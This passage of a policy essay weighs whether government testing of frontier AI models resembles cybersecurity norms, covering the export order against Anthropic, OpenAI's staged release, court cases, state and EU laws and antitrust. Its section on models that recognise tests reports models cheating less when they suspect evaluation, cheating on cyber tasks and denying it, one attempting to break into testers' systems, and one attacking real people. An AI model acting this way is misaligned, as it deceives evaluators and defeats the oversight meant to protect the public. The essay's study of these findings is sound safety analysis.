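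On the same day, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and offered staff and computing power to help with the tests. The company fairly described this as building on nearly two years of cooperation. But it was also negotiating the return of its two best models at the time, so the promise is poor evidence of an industry norm.

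The order also affects how much a developer can expect to gain from testing. Anthropic says that the US government and UK AISI both helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. This did not protect Anthropic from the order three days after launch. Kessler told the committee that CAISI assesses frontier models for the department, so a developer that submits a model to CAISI may be giving the department evidence for restricting the model. A test can also help a developer's case, since Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

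A developer might therefore prefer to keep its models away from CAISI, but Kessler gave it a reason not to. According to S&P Global, when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler said BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer didn't follow the voluntary route in the June order, and that the industry now knew this.

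Those tools may be weaker than they sound. The order's legal theory was new in at least two ways, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- It apparently treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only model weights.
- It treated using a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands.

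Congress is considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests some legislators think BIS lacks it now. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. If a court rejects the government's theory in this case or a later one, Kessler's warning will be much weaker.

### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 later in June. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. The first group was about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI submitted customers' names and officials gave feedback on them, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

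A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT‑5.6 Sol was similar to Mythos, not because officials had decided to be stricter in general. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest way to a broad release.

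Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared the model after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. OpenAI scheduled the full launch for July 9, thirteen days after the limited one. By its own terms, the June order can't be read as authorizing a licensing requirement, but a company that waits for clearance before selling its product acts much like one that needs a licence.

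Nobody outside the talks knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month and began working with them on the launch before Anthropic lost access to its models, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of its cooperation. However, OpenAI already knew what the Commerce Department could do when Lutnick discussed the model with its chief executive, Sam Altman, twelve days after sending the order to Anthropic. The Information described staggered releases as a "new normal" for AI companies since the confrontation with Anthropic.

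### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

Anthropic had been in a worse dispute with the government since the winter. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company insisted on keeping two limits in the contract, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or invoke a law that could compel it to provide its services. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

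More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing business with the company and designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic was the first American company to receive such a designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. It sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

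In August, Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under one of the laws. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) holds that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had first argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's model. That left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but not that it could punish the company this broadly. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

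In the second case, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for regulating AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. Lin had found that in one such incident, at the federal public health agency, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

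On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, November 2026).

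The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about testing, and Anthropic was already one of the companies most willing to have its models tested. So the dispute doesn't show that the government punishes developers for refusing tests. But other developers saw Anthropic lose a great deal of business for refusing a contract term it was legally free to refuse, and they might reasonably wonder what would happen if they turned down a different request.

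### Are companies following a norm or obeying the government?

One reading of these events is that a norm is forming. OpenAI and Anthropic made their first testing agreements in 2024, well before the government threatened anyone with export controls. Both also supplied models to UK AISI, which had no comparable power over them. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, it explained why and described its decision as voluntary. Anthropic objected to how the government had treated it, but not to government testing of models.

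The other reading is that companies comply because the government could hurt them in other ways. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a national security risk. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who sees "a backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, also calls it informal licensing. These critics mainly object that there are no published criteria and no way to appeal, so officials could treat one company more harshly than another.

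People who followed the Anthropic order closely disagreed about whether this had already happened. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) collects several explanations. Some people thought the administration was punishing Anthropic again, and Ball could not tell whether the motive was punishment or extreme caution about security. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic's marketing, arguing that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect the government to believe it. The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later fits the security explanation better, since OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration. But OpenAI got only a request and a short delay, while Anthropic got an order with penalties attached.

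The best evidence for choosing between the two readings is how both companies responded to the White House's September request about UK AISI. If they had felt strongly bound by a norm of government testing, they would probably have resisted the request, or at least objected in public. Instead, UK AISI reportedly missed several releases. The companies' earlier cooperation with Britain suggests they did have a habit of submitting models, but they followed the US government's wishes when the two conflicted.

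Obedience doesn't explain everything either. Meta had no testing agreement in May and does not seem to have suffered for it. The government has pressed hardest over models that are unusually good at hacking, so a developer whose models are weaker, or open, may feel little pressure. But for the few companies with the most capable closed models, American testing since June 2026 looks more like unwritten regulation than an industry norm. It could disappear faster than a norm would, because a new commerce secretary could stop asking for it.

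### What the law requires

Three laws in California, New York and the European Union apply to frontier models. None of them routinely requires a government test before release.

| Law | In force | What the developer must do | Government test before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish its safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish its safety framework and report serious incidents | No |
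| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Test its most capable models, reduce serious risks and report incidents | Not routinely, but the European Commission can test a model |

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by truthfully reporting that nobody outside the company tested the model, but it must do so publicly. Customers and journalists rarely get this information from the federal programme. The law also bans materially false statements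 about catastrophic risk, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The law does not require developers to give their models to that office or any other government body for testing.

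The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and document the results. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance or when the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can also restrict or recall a model and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

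A developer can sell a model without waiting for the Commission to test it, but it can't lawfully refuse if the Commission asks for access. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. These evaluators can be private. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

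Some voluntary practices have become law, but government testing mostly hasn't. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and California and New York now require something similar. Publishing a framework takes little work for a company that already has one, and a state can check that it exists without employing anyone who can evaluate a model. Government testing needs expert staff, secure computers and sometimes classified knowledge, which most states don't have.

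### Three proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on testing frontier models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals. All of them would set up evaluations, create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they would use testing differently:

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This comes closest to making a government test compulsory for every such release.
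- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could presumably see problems during development rather than just before launch. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.
- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Evaluators could still find that a model was dangerous, but developers would have no fixed standard to meet beforehand.

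Any of the three would give testing a firmer legal basis than the export order had.

### What the companies want

Anthropic supports mandatory testing and wants the government to be able to block unsafe models. It objected in June that the order did not come from "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It wants the same rules for every frontier developer, and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a law at least as strong, according to Gao.

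OpenAI wants one national standard in place of different state laws. Gao reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, favours getting California, New York, Illinois and other states to pass similar laws first, then having Congress adopt the result nationally. This plan would turn a de facto standard into a legal one. But if Congress copied what states require now, the national standard would mostly require disclosure.

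Google's Kent Walker proposes an independent body, supported by the industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. He would update existing laws to deal with specific harms, such as those to children. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have opposed early restrictions on open models, arguing that these models increase competition and help defenders. Each company's position suits its business fairly well. Anthropic already pays for extensive testing, so a mandate would cost it less than it would cost a rival that does little. Nvidia develops open models and sells chips to companies that use them.

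David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has gone further and accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that favour it. The accusation is hard to test, because a company that sincerely believed its products were dangerous would ask for much the same rules. Even if true, it wouldn't show whether the rules would be good, since a mandate could protect the public and still burden Anthropic's smaller competitors.

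Other opponents worry about how officials would use the power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that even the voluntary June order could let officials extend their control from model security to other matters, including content. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, quotes both his complaint about "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and Senator Bernie Sanders's opposite complaint that a voluntary order does almost nothing to protect Americans. President Trump withdrew the order's first draft because he did not want to slow the country in its competition with China.

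Both opponents and supporters of mandatory testing can cite the June order to Anthropic. Opponents can point out that when the government had the power to block models, it kept two from the public for more than two weeks over a flaw that may have been minor. Supporters can reply that this happened without a testing law, and that such a law could have required officials to publish criteria, show their evidence and hear an appeal. Supporters have the better argument about this case, because the lack of a testing law did not prevent the harm that opponents fear. But a testing law would also apply to many more releases, so even a small rate of mistakes could delay many harmless products.

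### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree to hold back untested models risk breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements that reduce competition. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports their claim that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

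The suit is about slowing development, not about government testing. A company that signs its own agreement with CAISI runs much less risk because it has made no agreement with a competitor. The risk increases if companies promise one another not to release a model until it has passed a test. Customers would then get new models later than they might have under competition, and a court would have to decide whether the safety benefits justified the delay.

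American companies had a similar worry about sharing information on cyberattacks. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC announced that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because the information is usually technical, such as the signature of a malicious program, and reveals little about prices or business plans. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted companies from antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange threat information or help one another against attacks. The temporary exemption lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress renewed it for a short period.

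Similar reasoning would probably allow AI companies to share some findings. After the June order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A description of a jailbreak is technical information, much like a malware signature, and sharing it doesn't stop anyone from selling a model.

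Neither the 2014 statement nor the 2015 act let companies agree to delay their products, so even a direct copy for AI would not protect a joint promise to wait for government tests. In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance like the 2014 statement would make it safer for companies to share test results and methods, but they would still need legal advice before agreeing to release only tested models.

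## Where does the comparison with cybersecurity hold, and where does it fail?

AI testing could become a norm without doing much good, so it matters both whether each difference from cybersecurity makes developers more likely to feel obliged to submit their models and whether it makes the tests more useful.

### A small industry with no pass mark

About 650 organisations could issue website certificates in 2011, whereas CAISI's agreements with five developers cover most of the leading American companies. A norm is more likely in a small industry because each company can easily find out what the others have agreed to, and a lone holdout is easy to notice. The norm is also more useful, since a few agreements can cover most of the models people use. But a small industry also makes it easier for officials to deal with each company privately, as they did in June 2026.

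A developer can't fail a government AI test the way a shop can fail the payment card standard or a business can fail Cyber Essentials, because neither CAISI nor UK AISI has published a minimum passing result. UK AISI's first trends report, in December 2025, covered more than 30 models, but techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes that the report presented aggregated results, so a customer would struggle to use them to choose between two products.

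The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that the report makes no policy recommendations and that testers could get around the safeguards of every system. Every model would therefore have failed a test that required it to resist all attacks. It might be more practical to require models to resist attacks for a minimum time. UK AISI's experts took minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. A government could require ten hours, for example, but would have to raise the figure as attackers improved.

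For now, developers mostly set their own thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records changes to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more. But Anthropic is free to disagree with METR, whereas browser makers don't let a certificate issuer decide whether it has broken the rules.

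Without a pass mark, companies can't fail the test, so they have little to fear from taking it. This probably makes testing more likely to become a norm, as it did for the NIST framework, but it also makes the norm less useful.

### Secret results and indifferent buyers

The NSA published the Orange Book and a list of the products it had rated. By contrast, the American threshold and testing framework for AI models are secret, which makes a norm less likely because outsiders can't see who has complied.

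If testers published their questions, developers could train models on the answers, and the scores would mean little. A detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could also help someone make one. But secrecy can also hide poor tests and ignored warnings.

Testers can withhold evidence and still disclose that they have done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers advance faster. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. CAISI could do much the same with classified findings.

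Buyers have put little pressure on AI developers to have their models tested. FIPS 140 vendors waited two years for a certificate because federal agencies wouldn't buy their products without one, but AI developers face no comparable group of customers. Without such customers, a testing norm is less likely to form and would be less useful, because developers gain little by doing well in the tests.

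This would be one of the easier differences to change. A government could require proof of testing in its contracts. Large cloud companies could also refuse to sell access to untested models, though several of them develop models themselves and would be judging their competitors.

### Open-weight and foreign models

A browser can reject a bad certificate wherever the issuer is based. Nobody has similar control over open-weight models, and the White House framework doesn't cover them or Chinese developers. These gaps probably make it easier to establish a norm among American developers of closed models, because some of the companies most likely to refuse testing are outside the framework. But the norm is less useful if anyone can download an untested model.

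Testing closed models is less useful the more closely open models trail them. If open models reach a dangerous level of hacking ability nine months after closed ones, testing the closed models gives hospitals and banks nine months to prepare. A gap of a few weeks would give them little time. A small gap could also weaken the norm, because developers of closed models would be delaying launches while competitors with open models nearly as capable did not.

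### Launches a few weeks apart

Computer vendors in the 1980s took three to six years to develop a product, and Orange Book ratings still often arrived too late. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated November 9, announced what was at least the company's fourth major launch in five months, after those of June 9, September 1 and September 22. The September launches were only 21 days apart, so if the government had kept each model for the full 30 days before launch, the two reviews would have overlapped.

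Testers who start early may test a different version from the one the public gets. METR (2026) dates its observations on Mythos 5.2 to September 23, almost seven weeks before the launch, and describes the version it tested as an early snapshot. The problem could get worse, since ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as in the previous year.

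Frequent launches could make a norm more likely by making submission routine, or less likely because a delay hurts a developer more when competitors launch every few weeks. They more clearly make testing less useful, because results go out of date sooner.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a firewall, an AI model may detect signs of a test in its instructions and surroundings, and behave differently as a result. A firewall's owner may tidy up before an inspection, but the firewall itself blocks the same traffic whether or not an inspector is watching.

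UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of unreleased models. In 96% of runs in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

The 96% figure counts the runs in which the possibility of being in a test came up, whether or not the model concluded that it was in one or behaved differently as a result. The figure also needs a comparison with ordinary use. If Mythos 5.2 had the same suspicion in 95% of ordinary jobs, it would be bad at telling tests from real work, and its behaviour in tests might still be a fair guide to its behaviour outside them. Testers would have much more reason to worry if it was suspicious in only 5% of ordinary jobs.

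Anthropic has tried to measure whether such suspicions affect what a model does. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic didn't report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

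A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) put two Claude models in an environment that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
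| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The work took only a couple of days, the figures come from a single artificial environment, and peralice calls the results tentative. But if the pattern held more widely, a model that cheated 7% of the time in testing would cheat almost five times as often in ordinary use.

Models that suspect they are being tested can also behave worse. Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a UK AISI cyber test in July 2026, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replays of the scenario. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Testers therefore can't correct for test awareness just by assuming that models behave worse outside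 the test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise them to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real.

A model's awareness of being tested matters less when testers want to know what it is able to do. If it breaks into a dummy network, it has the skill, whatever it believed at the time. But testers have to check that it really did the task. Constantin reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) that all five frontier models UK AISI checked for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. In one case, a misconfigured test was impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. UK AISI regards its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

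Tests can also be too easy. Before the June launch, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

Testers often read a model's written reasoning to work out what happened, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models UK AISI had tested earlier could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the December findings, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

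None of this stops a company from submitting a model, so test awareness probably has little effect on whether a norm forms. But it could make the norm much less useful, especially for tests of how a model tends to behave.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes relied only on the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

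They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Anthropic itself acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

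If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, testing provides less reassurance with each more capable release. Security certificates also go out of date, but a firewall doesn't become more capable in the meantime.

Evaluators can partly get around this by looking at more than test results. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, proposes giving outside evaluators lasting, deep access to developers. These evaluators could check whether training had rewarded a model for undermining its developers, and whether the model had tried to do so during real work inside the company.

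On October 15, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors have, and it cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Evaluators could learn much more from this access than from 30 days with a copy of a model. But the access depends on Anthropic's continued consent, and METR's November assessment shows that the company can still keep important evidence from the public.

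### The testers' money and independence

CAISI could not afford to put teams like that inside many companies. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, CAISI's $10 million budget would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for computing. UK AISI's budget would pay for about eight times as many.

Money limits government testing, and so does the need to run tests securely. After the July incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while several teams set up live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. It resumed most evaluations only around October 1, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). So even if it had received all the models released in September in time, it might not have been able to run its most dangerous cyber tests on them.

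CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. ABC News reports that the administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent body, has been filling in.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former officials anonymously told the Associated Press, in the story that ABC News carried, that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI.

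Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others argue that the centre could gain influence and perhaps money by being closer to the president. Both could happen. Companies would probably be more willing to submit models to testers with the president's backing, but the public would have more reason to doubt the results. Publishing the evidence would help, as it does with American crash tests, where the government sets safety standards and also shares the test data with car buyers.

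Private testers have conflicts of interest too. FIPS 140 laboratories depend on fees from the vendors whose products they test. METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 on much the same terms as Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic could again edit the summary.

### How long the security rules took

Supporters of the comparison can point out that AI testing is still young. The table shows the number of calendar years from the start of each voluntary practice to the first binding duty. Most of the figures are ranges because more than one start or end date is plausible.

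| Practice | Voluntary start | Binding duty | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | 1983 | 1987 directive to federal agencies, with a 1992 deadline | 4–9 |
| Payment card standard | 1999 (Visa's programme) or 2004 (joint standard) | 2009 Nevada law | 5–10 |
| Secure software development | 2004 (Microsoft's rule) or 2020 (NIST's framework) | 2022 federal memorandum or 2024 first forms; withdrawn in 2026 | 2–20 |
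| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | 2014 | 2017 order to federal agencies | 3 |
| Website certificate rules | 2006 (forum) or 2011 (rules) | 2012, through browsers rather than law | 1–6 |
| Britain's connected-device code | 2018 | 2022 act, in force 2024 | 4–6 |
| Google's 90-day flaw deadline | 2014 | None | 12 so far |
| Secure by Design pledge | 2024 | None | 2 so far |
| Publishing AI safety frameworks | 2024 (Seoul) | 2025 California law, in force 2026 | 1–2 |
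| Government testing of AI models | 2023 (Bletchley) or 2024 (US agreements) | No routine duty | 2–3 so far |

The six security practices that became binding took a median of 3.5 years to do so by the shortest count for each, and 7.5 years by the longest. Government testing of AI is therefore either almost due to become binding or less than halfway there, depending on the count. It has barely begun if we start from the American cyber-testing framework, which officials finished in August 2026, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

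The definition of "binding" is just as flexible. Nevada's law covers one state, and two of the other duties apply only to federal agencies. The EU's AI Act could even count as making government testing binding already, because the European Commission can demand access to a model. The medians also leave out practices that never became binding, so they can't be used to estimate how likely AI testing is to become binding.

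### The best arguments on each side

The best argument for the comparison is that security practices also spread from a few leading companies before they were strict or easy to measure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes a similar argument about AI. He calls it a "race to the top", in which a developer raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that AI can be built responsibly. He thinks this works far better if the company is at the frontier. The leading developers already know the government's testers, and California turned a voluntary promise about safety frameworks into law within two years. A pass mark and public results could come later, as browser makers tightened the certificate rules over time.

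But browser makers could shut out issuers that broke the rules, and Anthropic has no such power over Google or xAI. A leading company can also weaken standards. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was answering, objected that Anthropic had abandoned its commitments to slow or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

The best argument against the comparison is that the most successful security programmes checked something fairly stable, and someone could use the results to shut a company out. By contrast, an AI model may behave differently in a test than in normal use and may be out of date within weeks, and customers may never learn what the testers found.

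Defenders of the comparison can reply that governments have the power to exclude, as the export order against Anthropic showed, though an export order is not an industry norm. They can also reply that evaluators inside companies can examine models' real work. They can add that Common Criteria evaluations spread even though researchers found as many flaws in evaluated products as in others, but this suggests only that testing can spread, not that it will prevent harm.

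The comparison is strongest for tests of specific dangerous skills. A government could set a threshold for hacking ability, test each model against it and require stronger safeguards for models that exceed it, much as a security standard does. Testing whether a model will behave well when nobody is checking is harder. It probably requires access to the model's training and everyday use, a kind of access that FIPS 140 laboratories never needed.
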